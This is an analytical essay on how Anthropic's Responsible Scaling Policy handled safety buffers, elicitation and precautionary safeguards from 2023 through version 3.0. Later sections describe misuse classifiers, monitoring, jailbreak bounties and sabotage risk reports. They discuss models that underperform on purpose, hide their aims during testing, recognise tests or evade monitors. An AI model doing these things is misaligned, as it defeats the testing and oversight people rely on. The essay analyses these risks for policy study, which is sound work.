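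AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by time horizon, here the length of hacking task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, and the trend in time horizon over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that keeps its token limit fixed will therefore tend to miss more capability with each generation, even if its testing procedure was adequate at first.

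This kind of under-elicitation is cheap to reduce. AISI's attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, far below the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in its 2023 policy. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but it is still a weak reason for a company that trains frontier models to set a tight token limit.

### Why a measure built on pretraining misses these gains

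Prediction error, Anthropic's suggested measure of effective compute, doesn't reflect gains from larger token budgets or better agent software. Reinforcement learning after pretraining changes the model itself, by rewarding it for correct answers or completed tasks. Prediction error doesn't reflect much of this gain either, because a model that has learned to check its own work doesn't necessarily predict text any better.

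Counting raw computation doesn't solve the problem. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, which raised the total by a factor of 1.04. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, a developer would need 80 times as much reinforcement learning to trigger a test on raw computation alone.

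How much capability a tester can bring out with this kind of training depends on the method. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an AI agent tried to improve a model's performance on school mathematics by fine-tuning it on example answers. After the agent had tried many variations, the model scored 47.8%. When the researchers took over from an earlier point and switched to reinforcement learning, the score reached 65.2% within the remaining budget. The experiment was small, but a developer that fine-tunes with the wrong method could miss a similar share of a dangerous ability without noticing.

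Fine-tuning can also improve an ability that the developer wasn't targeting. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 for helpfulness and harmlessness before releasing it, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) found that the release version completed a few more autonomous tasks than an earlier version.

Prediction error still helps to predict what a given amount of reinforcement learning will achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models after the same amount of reinforcement learning and finds that those with lower prediction error beforehand consistently do better. But prediction error can't be used to predict how much reinforcement learning the developer, or someone who steals the model, will do. Performance follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning continues, and researchers can't reliably tell where the curve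 will flatten until the run reaches that point.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* provides more support for forecasting. Extrapolating from the early part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) closely predicted the final result. A developer could extrapolate in the same way to estimate how much capability more of the same training would add. But the study also found that performance plateaus at different levels for different training methods, so a forecast for the current method doesn't apply to a better one.

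A deeper difficulty with expressing a buffer in effective compute is that the same enhancement can improve some abilities far more than others. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences was equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 3,900 on one measure and gave no gain on many others, so no single number describes how much it improves a model. A sixfold margin measured by prediction error could be wide for one dangerous ability and nonexistent for another. A developer could instead estimate the gain separately for each danger by running the relevant tests on models of several sizes, with and without the enhancement. This would take a lot of work, and it would fail for any ability that smaller models don't show at all.

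### From factors to months

How long a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, a buffer of *B* lasts

**12 × ln B / ln g months**

If developers quadruple their training compute each year and better algorithms triple what they get from it, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts 12 × ln 6 / ln 12, or about 8.7 months, and a fourfold interval lasts about 6.7 months. Both growth rates are assumptions, and different rates would change these durations considerably.

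| Yearly growth in effective compute | Sixfold buffer | Fourfold interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (computation quadruples, algorithms stand still) | 15.5 months | 12 months | 3.5 months |
| 12-fold (computation quadruples, algorithms triple) | 8.7 months | 6.7 months | 2 months |
| 30-fold (computation grows fivefold, algorithms sixfold) | 6.3 months | 4.9 months | 1.4 months |

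The interval takes up about 77% of the buffer in every row because both shrink in proportion as growth speeds up. The last column is the time left, in the worst case, to finish the tests and install safeguards if enhancements add no capability.

Developers train models in separate runs, so effective compute can grow faster during a run than the yearly average suggests. A 100-day run on a fixed number of chips that ends with ten times the effective compute of the previous model would reach four times that model's level on day 40 and six times on day 60. The increase from four to six times would therefore take 20 days, rather than the two months shown in the table.

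The same formula converts enhancements into time. At twelvefold growth a year, a gain of 5 equals about 8 months of progress and a gain of 20 about 14 months. During those months, a developer may be planning its safeguards around the next training run while someone else releases new agent software that provides the same improvement.

AISI's hacking results allow a rough check on the survey's range, though AISI didn't make this calculation. An increase in the time horizon from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. At twelvefold growth a year, that is about a 15-fold increase in effective compute. Using the steeper trend at the larger budget instead reduces the gain to about 8 months, or 5.5-fold. Both figures lie within the old range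 of 5 to 20, but they depend on the assumed growth rate and apply only to hacking, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Testing the sixfold buffer

With a fourfold interval between tests, an enhancement worth a factor of 5 requires a 20-fold buffer, and one worth a factor of 20 requires an 80-fold buffer, even if training stops during the tests. A sixfold buffer would be far too small in either case.

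But that is the worst case, and Anthropic also tested every three months. If effective compute grows steadily by a factor of 12 a year, it rises by a factor of only 1.9 in three months, so a scheduled test would come well before the fourfold rule required one. The sixfold buffer would then leave a factor of 3.2 for everything else. Enhancements that arrive evenly and add up to a factor of 5 over a year contribute about 1.5 in three months, and those that add up to 20 contribute about 2.1. Even with another 25% for training that continues during the tests, both stay below 3.2.

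The sixfold buffer could cover steady progress if tests are frequent, but not sudden changes. A large training run can use up the whole buffer within three months, and a new technique can add a year's worth of enhancement at once.

Defenders of a modest buffer can reply that the test result already includes much of the gain. If a technique can yield a factor of 20 and the tester has achieved a factor of 10, the remaining *e* is only 2. Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best available enhancements for this reason, and METR's results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that competent testers can come close to the best existing software. But a fourfold interval allows a remaining *e* of at most 1.5, so testers would have to be good enough to achieve a factor of at least 13 out of a possible 20.

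The reply works only for techniques that exist on the day of the test. A tester in September 2023 couldn't have used the training recipe that DeepSeek published in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The tester's effort also has to match the resources of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores Microsoft 75% for linking its elicitation to those resources, and asks for specifics such as how much computation goes into fine-tuning. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case better tools and larger budgets may not reveal what it can do.

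How much these later gains matter depends on who controls the model. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that a developer that runs a model on its own systems can monitor how customers use it and block risky enhancements, which reduces the need for a buffer. The developer can also test the model again when a new technique appears. It can do neither once the weights have been stolen or released. From then on, enhancements accumulate for as long as anyone keeps the model, and a fixed buffer can only delay when the model crosses the threshold.

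METR has handled some of this uncertainty by making a judgement about future models instead of setting a number. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models replicating on their own. It later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it to be such an increment, with no important change in design, training incentives or what the model had access to. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so even the starting point for a buffer may be very uncertain.

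The right size for a safety buffer depends on how fast enhancements accumulate, which is not yet known. Davidson and colleagues listed this as future work that would inform the design of safety buffers. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel attempted a forecast that they hoped might help with policies like Anthropic's, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Anthropic later acknowledged that it couldn't predict how large a buffer it would need. If enhancements add a factor of 5 a year in small steps, a factor of 6 is a reasonable buffer for a developer that tests every three months. If the same gain arrives in a single month, the developer needs a much larger buffer or a rule requiring it to retest as soon as the new technique appears.

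## Why Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on October 15, 2024, without the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently what buffer to require, although it still hoped to be able to do so. At the same time, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version, in which it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer.

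### How close Claude 3 Opus came

In the policy's first year, Anthropic tested its models in three domains: hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Four Anthropic teams were working on the tests and their methods, according to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company published overviews of its assessments of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

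For autonomy, Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus against the trigger it had proposed in 2023, which was passing half of the five placeholder tasks. Its evaluation teams didn't believe that the model had crossed this trigger or any other. But *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes passages from the overview that show the teams had limited confidence in their measurements. They expected they had "substantially under-elicited" the model, and they listed several reasons it might be able to reach a trigger that it hadn't reached in their tests. Training away the model's refusals, instead of training a version without them from scratch, might have damaged its abilities or made them harder to draw out. The teams' prompts and agent software were also probably far from the best available, especially in the CBRN tests.

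An Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy commented under the post that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that it was unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the post, also thought this unlikely. The model's distance from the thresholds was therefore Anthropic's main protection in the first year. The exact size of the buffer, whether fourfold, sixfold or tenfold, matters little until a model comes close to a threshold, and by then an error in elicitation can decide the result.

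Stein-Perlman also accused Anthropic of misdescribing its autonomy threshold, because the Claude 3 Opus overview treated a 50% score on the five tasks as an early warning rather than the definition of ASL-3. Another commenter in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the definition refers to tasks listed in an appendix, which offers them only as examples of a wider class. On this reading, a model crosses the threshold if it can pass half of all tasks of that kind, and the five tasks are used to estimate whether it can. Stein-Perlman withdrew the criticism, apologized, and corrected what he had said elsewhere.

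The correction means Anthropic didn't change its threshold without saying so, but it doesn't show that there was a buffer. If the five tasks are a sample of the wider class and have the same pass mark, the trigger is at the threshold. Five tasks is also a small sample. A model that can pass 60% of all such tasks is over the threshold, but has a 32% chance of passing no more than two of five random tasks. The commenter who had defended Anthropic thought this made the test a poor early warning, unless Anthropic had chosen unusually easy tasks or the lenient rule of one success in ten tries compensated.

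### What the compliance review found

Anthropic found four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its policy and judged that all posed minimal risk. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Finally, the buffer was missing in one domain, which Anthropic did not name.

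The three-day delay was trivial. In version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that the effective scale of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, a rate that adds 3% in three days. Omitting elicitation techniques from an evaluation can make a much larger difference. Davidson and colleagues' survey found large gains from techniques like these, though its figures don't apply directly to tests for weapons or hacking. If effective scale grew fourfold between evaluations, the sixfold buffer left room for only a further factor of 1.5.

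Anthropic believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Stein-Perlman didn't accept this, because it conflicted with the Claude 3 Opus overview and the review's own list of missing techniques. The employee's admission of significant under-elicitation supports him. Anthropic said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

On the buffer, Anthropic wrote that it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough estimates. It considered this acceptable while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This position is awkward because a buffer is most useful for models near a threshold, and Anthropic was dropping the requirement while expecting that it might later need quantitative predictions.

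### From a pass mark to a case for safety

Version 2.0 introduced a two-stage assessment. Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed. A model qualifies if its effective compute has risen at least fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated. If neither applies, no further testing is necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can still order a full assessment.

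Anthropic also changed how it planned to track effective compute. In 2023, its example measure was a model's error in predicting unseen text. It now proposed measuring performance on a weighted collection of datasets relevant to the thresholds, such as coding and science. If a developer trains a model heavily on biology papers, its error on ordinary text may barely change, while its error on scientific text falls sharply. The new measure is therefore more closely related to the dangers the thresholds address. But Anthropic called the method an open research question and planned to apply it only during pretraining. The six-month rule covered gains from agent software and later fine-tuning.

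In the second stage, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The case has four parts:

- **Threats.** Anthropic identifies who might misuse the model, how they would do it, and which missing abilities hold them back. It also argues that it hasn't overlooked a substantial danger.
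- **Tests.** It provides strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that low scores don't come from badly designed tests.
- **Elicitation.** Researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's try to get useful results from versions of the model without safety training. They do at least some basic fine-tuning.
- **Forecasts.** Anthropic estimates informally how much further training and elicitation will improve the results before the next full assessment.

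It aimed to finish the assessment and reach a decision within about a month.

The elicitation requirement replaced the old allowance of 1% of the training cost. That allowance grew with the developer's budget, even if the likely thieves had no more money than before. Matching the elicitation effort to the attacker's resources makes more sense, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

Forecasts played a small part. Anthropic said it would try to improve them until it could rely on them to judge risk, which implies that it couldn't yet.

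Anthropic also included "headroom" in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning products, or stole it in the months after testing and improved it. This headroom comes closest to the old buffer, but Anthropic gave no size for it and said that such future effects were very difficult to estimate. Anthropic counted an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

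The old buffer covered any growth up to a factor of six. The new standard leaves out surprising advances, and Anthropic didn't define "surprising". Anthropic informally estimated that enhancements add a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.7 in six months, so it should expect a gain of that size. If new agent software added a factor of 10 in one month, that would presumably count as a surprise. A model could then become dangerous soon after its assessment even though Anthropic had followed its policy.

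### An earlier checkpoint for autonomy

Anthropic kept an explicit early trigger for one danger. In 2023, one of its two ASL-3 thresholds was an early ability to replicate autonomously. In version 2.0, Anthropic concluded that this ability didn't require ASL-3 safeguards, and said it had chosen the threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were.

The new threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. The ability to perform a wide range of 2-to-8-hour software engineering tasks became a checkpoint below it. If a model can't do those tasks, Anthropic concludes that it hasn't reached the threshold. If it can, Anthropic tests for the threshold directly, and aims to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then.

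The gap between completing a day's programming task and replacing a researcher is a safety buffer measured in test difficulty. It is probably wide, although nobody has converted it into effective compute or months. Anthropic created this buffer by raising the threshold, not by moving the checkpoint earlier. A model that would have needed stronger safeguards under the old policy now prompted only more testing and preparation. The new policy had no comparable checkpoint for CBRN weapons.

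Anthropic kept the fourfold and six-month assessment rules in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025). In version 2.1, it also split the research threshold in two and added a higher threshold for weapons.

### A longer interval uses up the old buffer

Anthropic said it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The review partly supports this, since the teams had missed a deadline and still left out standard techniques. But a model can improve more in six months than in three, so a longer interval requires a larger buffer.

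Figures that Anthropic published to define a dramatic acceleration allow an estimate of the size of the difference. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used for frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms multiplied its effect by 2.8 a year and post-training enhancements by a further 3. Together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. Spread evenly over the year, that growth gives the following factors.

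| Time since the last assessment | Computation and algorithms | Enhancements | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 months (three, plus a month of testing) | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 3.4 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 7 months (six, plus a month of testing) | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.0 |

A sixfold buffer would have comfortably covered average progress if Anthropic tested every three months. With six months between tests, average progress would have used up almost the whole buffer before testing began and exceeded it by the time testing ended. To keep a numerical buffer with the longer interval, Anthropic would have needed a buffer of about eightfold, plus an allowance for anything the testers missed.

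These growth rates are uncertain. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman suspected that the factor of 3 for enhancements was too high and that growth might slow. If enhancements added nothing, seven months of progress would be a factor of 4.2, within the old sixfold buffer. But a single large training run can bring much faster progress than the average.

He also noticed that Anthropic promised to make its preliminary checks "routinely" without saying how often. If it made one every two months, it might check a model after five and a half months, find that no full assessment was due, and not check again until seven and a half months. By then, average progress would amount to a factor of 9.3. Commenters agreed that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months, and Stein-Perlman said he was mostly annoyed that such wording made it hard to tell exactly what the company had promised.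 One commenter thought the new rule sensibly fixed when tests start instead of when they finish, since nobody knows in advance how long a thorough assessment will take.

Anthropic could have run quick tests against the thresholds every three months and a thorough assessment every six months. The preliminary check only partly does this, because its automated tests in the relevant domains measure how much a model has improved since the last assessment rather than how close the model is to a threshold.

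### Keeping the fourfold rule and dropping the sixfold one

Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but dropped the sixfold buffer, although both were in effective compute, which it admitted it was still learning to measure. The fourfold rule compares two existing models, so Anthropic can run the same tests on both and see how much has changed. To use the sixfold buffer, Anthropic would have to compare an existing model with a dangerous one that nobody has built. That would mean predicting both the score at which a model becomes dangerous and the effective compute at which a model will reach that score.

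Anthropic's reason for dropping the sixfold figure is good as far as measurement goes, since a precise figure that can't be measured gives false confidence. Anthropic also argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be much stricter than the threshold they represent. Its most accurate tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

A developer that can't measure its distance from a threshold has more reason to keep a safety margin. Anthropic could have kept the sixfold figure as a planning assumption, published its rough predictions with wide ranges, or tested more often. Instead, it removed the figure and doubled the time between tests in the same revision.

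Anthropic did add one protection for models near a threshold. In version 2.0, the officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model is just below a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready. Suppose the threshold is at 100 units of effective compute and a model is at 80. Anthropic could train up to 320 units before the fourfold rule required another full assessment. To stay under the threshold, the officer would have to limit growth to 1.25-fold, or less if enhancements were likely to arrive in the meantime. This is more efficient than a fixed buffer because it slows only the models that are close to a threshold. But the officer isn't obliged to set a limit, and choosing one requires estimating the model's distance from the threshold, which Anthropic said it couldn't do with confidence.

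### Critics of the change

Anthropic presented the revision as a more flexible and nuanced approach in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. A member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, thought it went in the wrong direction. In comments quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he objected that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with qualitative descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience, and he feared that Anthropic could loosen its criteria as models improved, particularly under pressure from competitors.

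Stein-Perlman agreed that the new version was vaguer, but he didn't think the old one had been precise. Its clearest number was the 50% score for autonomy, and Anthropic had described even those tasks as illustrative. In one respect, the old policy had been less strict than critics assumed when they compared it with the new one. Anthropic had no confident way to tell whether it was meeting the sixfold figure, even though the figure looked objective.

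The old policy had an advantage for outsiders because a model passing the tests was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards, a pause or a change to the policy. Under version 2.0, Anthropic can change its tests without amending the policy, and a model that does better than expected may lead only to a longer argument in an internal report. This removes the temptation to move a trigger after a model has set it off, but the public also loses an event that might have revealed that a model had come close to a capability threshold. To partly replace it, Anthropic promised to describe, where possible, the test results that would show that a model was no longer safe under its existing safeguards.

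Stein-Perlman thought the move to judgement made the decision procedure much more important, and he found the procedure weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case for safety is good enough. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before going ahead, but the policy doesn't require either body to approve it. Anthropic committed to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that a report existed and covered all four parts without judging whether the headroom was large enough.

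He wanted strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that he knew of no organisation able to do it at the time. Someone from METR answered that its capacity was limited, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle, and that it would be misleading to suggest that nobody could do anything useful. Auditing matters more without the buffer because outsiders could at least cite a number when challenging the company, whereas a case built on judgement needs someone independent to examine it. In October 2024 Anthropic had committed to seek outside experts' comments but had not agreed to accept their conclusions.

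Stein-Perlman partly accepted Anthropic's position. He complained that the new security requirements consisted of general themes, but then concluded that committing to goals was better than committing to specific measures when nobody yet knew which measures would work best. He added that strong commitments of that kind require external auditing. The same argument applies to the buffer.

### A margin or a burden of proof

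Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to act when a model passed a test. In version 2.0, Anthropic promises to act as though a model has crossed the capability threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough from it.

This can be stricter than a numerical buffer. Under the old rules, a score below the pass mark triggered nothing, even if the testers distrusted it because their prompts were poor or two tests conflicted. Under the new rules, enough doubt about a low score is a reason for stronger safeguards. The safety margin also depends on the quality of the evidence, because a developer with crude tests can make a convincing case only for a model well below the capability threshold.

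But how strict this is depends on what "unlikely" and "sufficiently far" mean, and Anthropic quantified neither. Someone who accepts a 10% chance that the model will cross the threshold before the next assessment needs a much smaller buffer than someone who accepts 1%. The sixfold buffer didn't specify an acceptable probability either, but it set a minimum that Anthropic couldn't lower under commercial pressure without visibly changing the policy. Under version 2.0, two executives can accept a smaller margin for one model than for the last, and people outside the company might not know.

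The policy therefore still included a margin, but it didn't specify the margin's size and required Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic still defined evaluations as tests meant to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability. It also expected that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk from models that hadn't been shown to be close to a threshold, and that it would then choose to apply the stronger safeguards anyway, as it did in 2025.

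## Anthropic since 2025, precautionary safeguards in place of a numerical margin

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the CBRN weapons threshold that requires them. This was a precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer can't rule that out. OpenAI later did the same with some of its models.

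The 2024 rules put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which was hard to meet in biology. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) summarises the company's later explanation that some models had approached the critical levels but no one could establish whether they had passed them, and that the available biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

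A small trial with human participants may not settle whether a model is harmless or dangerous. In an invented example, 20 novices attempt a laboratory planning exercise with a model's help and another 20 with only the internet. Eight succeed with the model and four without it, so the model seems to double the success rate. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. If the company regards a ratio below 1.5 as harmless and one above 4 as dangerous, the trial rules out neither. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.8. The company can then say that the model is below the threshold for danger, but still not that it is harmless.

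A result in this grey zone now leads to safeguards, so a developer that wants to avoid unnecessary ones has a reason to run larger and better trials.

### The safeguards and their costs

Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. It described four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls would let vetted customers, such as safety testers, use the model with looser restrictions.
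- Classifiers, which are separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each request and score the answer as the model wrote it.
- Slower monitoring would run after the fact. A small, cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A response team would patch newly found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the restrictions.

Each layer has ongoing drawbacks. Classifiers need extra computation on every request, though the vast majority have nothing to do with weapons. They also block some legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask similar questions. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and its classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request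 in a thousand. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day to stop at most ten dangerous ones. Exempting trusted users reduces the number of legitimate requests blocked, but someone has to vet those users.

The security plans were longer still and included requiring several people to approve access to the model's weights, allowing only approved software to run on staff computers, searching offices for surveillance devices, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. These measures take staff time and slow researchers who need the weights for ordinary work.

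Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, excluded sophisticated insiders and employees under a foreign state's control from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons at this level comes from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows a weakness of letting a developer define the safeguards it is about to need.

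Applying safeguards early was much less disruptive than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023 if safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic could still release Claude Opus 4, though it had to accept extra computation, wrongly blocked requests and more security work. This reduces the pressure to explain away a worrying test result, because admitting uncertainty no longer means stopping work. But this approach works only if the developer has safeguards it can switch on.

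The protections also need constant upkeep. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. The programme pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks and had attracted hundreds of people. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bounties run between April 20 and September 11. The current policy commits Anthropic to classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, but leaves it free to find designs that use less computation or block fewer legitimate requests.

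### When Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out AI research ability

For weapons, Anthropic could apply safeguards it had already designed, but the threshold for AI research was harder to handle. AI R&D-4, the lower of the two research thresholds it separated in March 2025, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. The main danger was that a model working inside Anthropic might sabotage the company's research or safety measures. Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

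Anthropic determined that neither Claude Opus 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 capability threshold. But it warned in the system card it published with each model that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming difficult. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic repeated the warning and added that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Assessments came to rely partly on judgement because a test can show that a model completes a set of research tasks, but not that it can do the rest of an entry-level researcher's job, such as choosing what to try next, noticing when a result is wrong and keeping a project going for months. As models master the tasks that testers can score automatically, the remaining evidence is largely opinion about work that nobody can score.

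Anthropic responded by doing part of what the threshold would have required without declaring that a model had crossed it. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and in February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6. Deciding whether to write a report was easier than ruling out AI R&D-4, because Anthropic only had to compare two of its own models instead of comparing a model with a human researcher.

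The precaution was narrower than it had been for weapons. Classifiers make a model harder to misuse, but a report doesn't by itself make a model less capable of sabotage. A report is useful because the developer has to check its monitoring and open its reasoning to criticism.

By August 2026, this analysis had become part of a much longer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which makes several separate claims to argue that catastrophic sabotage is unlikely. The report says models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so they would struggle to do serious damage unnoticed. Anthropic expects little harm from the misaligned behaviour it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that its tests have missed severe and pervasive misalignment in a model. If one of these claims is wrong, monitoring, code review and restrictions on what models can reach are meant to catch the damage.

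An argument of this kind can hold even if one part fails. If a catastrophe required three independent failures, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability would be one in a thousand. But the failures probably aren't independent. A model good enough at deception to hide its aims during testing would also be better at avoiding the monitors, so the true figure could be much closer to one in ten. Anthropic lists related limitations in the report, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their covert abilities may be stronger than it thinks, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. A sudden change in abilities would also defeat a safety buffer.

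### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks after the statement on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 and later |
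|---|---|---|
| Central commitment | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | A company plan, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| When a full assessment is due | After fourfold growth in effective compute or six months of enhancements | Every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable or riskier models |
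| Early trigger for autonomy | A checkpoint at 2-to-8-hour software tasks | None |
| Safety margin | "Headroom" of unspecified size | None specified |

The fourfold rule, the last interval that Anthropic measured in effective compute, now appears only in the policy's changelog, alongside the sixfold buffer. Anthropic also dropped the autonomy checkpoint, though it wrote that it might be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. Such a threshold would restore a safety buffer for AI research, but version 3.0 doesn't include one.

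Anthropic said it couldn't yet specify in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most dangerous abilities, it expects this to require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed. In its own plan, Anthropic lists ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment testing and the reports, and says it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

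Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition rather than measurement. It argued that total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. TuttoTech reports that political conditions in the United States had made strict federal regulation unlikely, and that Anthropic's leaders thought rigid commitments could put the company at a disadvantage.

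Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations involving a highly capable model, which it defines by the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has to match them. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* said that, in practice, Anthropic would no longer stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could also pause in other circumstances, as it could under version 3.0.

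### Objections to the new policy

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that it was better for Anthropic to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its commitments than to break them without warning. But he argued that people had relied on those commitments, and that abandoning them made it harder for companies to cooperate with each other and with governments in the future. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change but was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thought the mistake had been to make such specific ones.

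In a follow-up, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Its contents can change at any time, and its central standard is making a strong argument, so outsiders mostly have to trust the people judging the argument. He also shared a test suggested by Peter Wildeford, under which Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead.

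TuttoTech also mentions the worry that risk could now rise gradually without any single event setting off an alarm. For safety buffers, this is the strongest objection. Each model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last. A company that compares each model with its predecessor may therefore never find a reason to stop, whereas a fixed trigger, even a crude one, responds to the accumulated change.

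Version 3.0 partly addresses this in two ways. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report, so small increases in capability between reports are counted together. The Chief Executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if their decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Version 2.0 required them only to inform those bodies. Anthropic later gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

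### Months between reports

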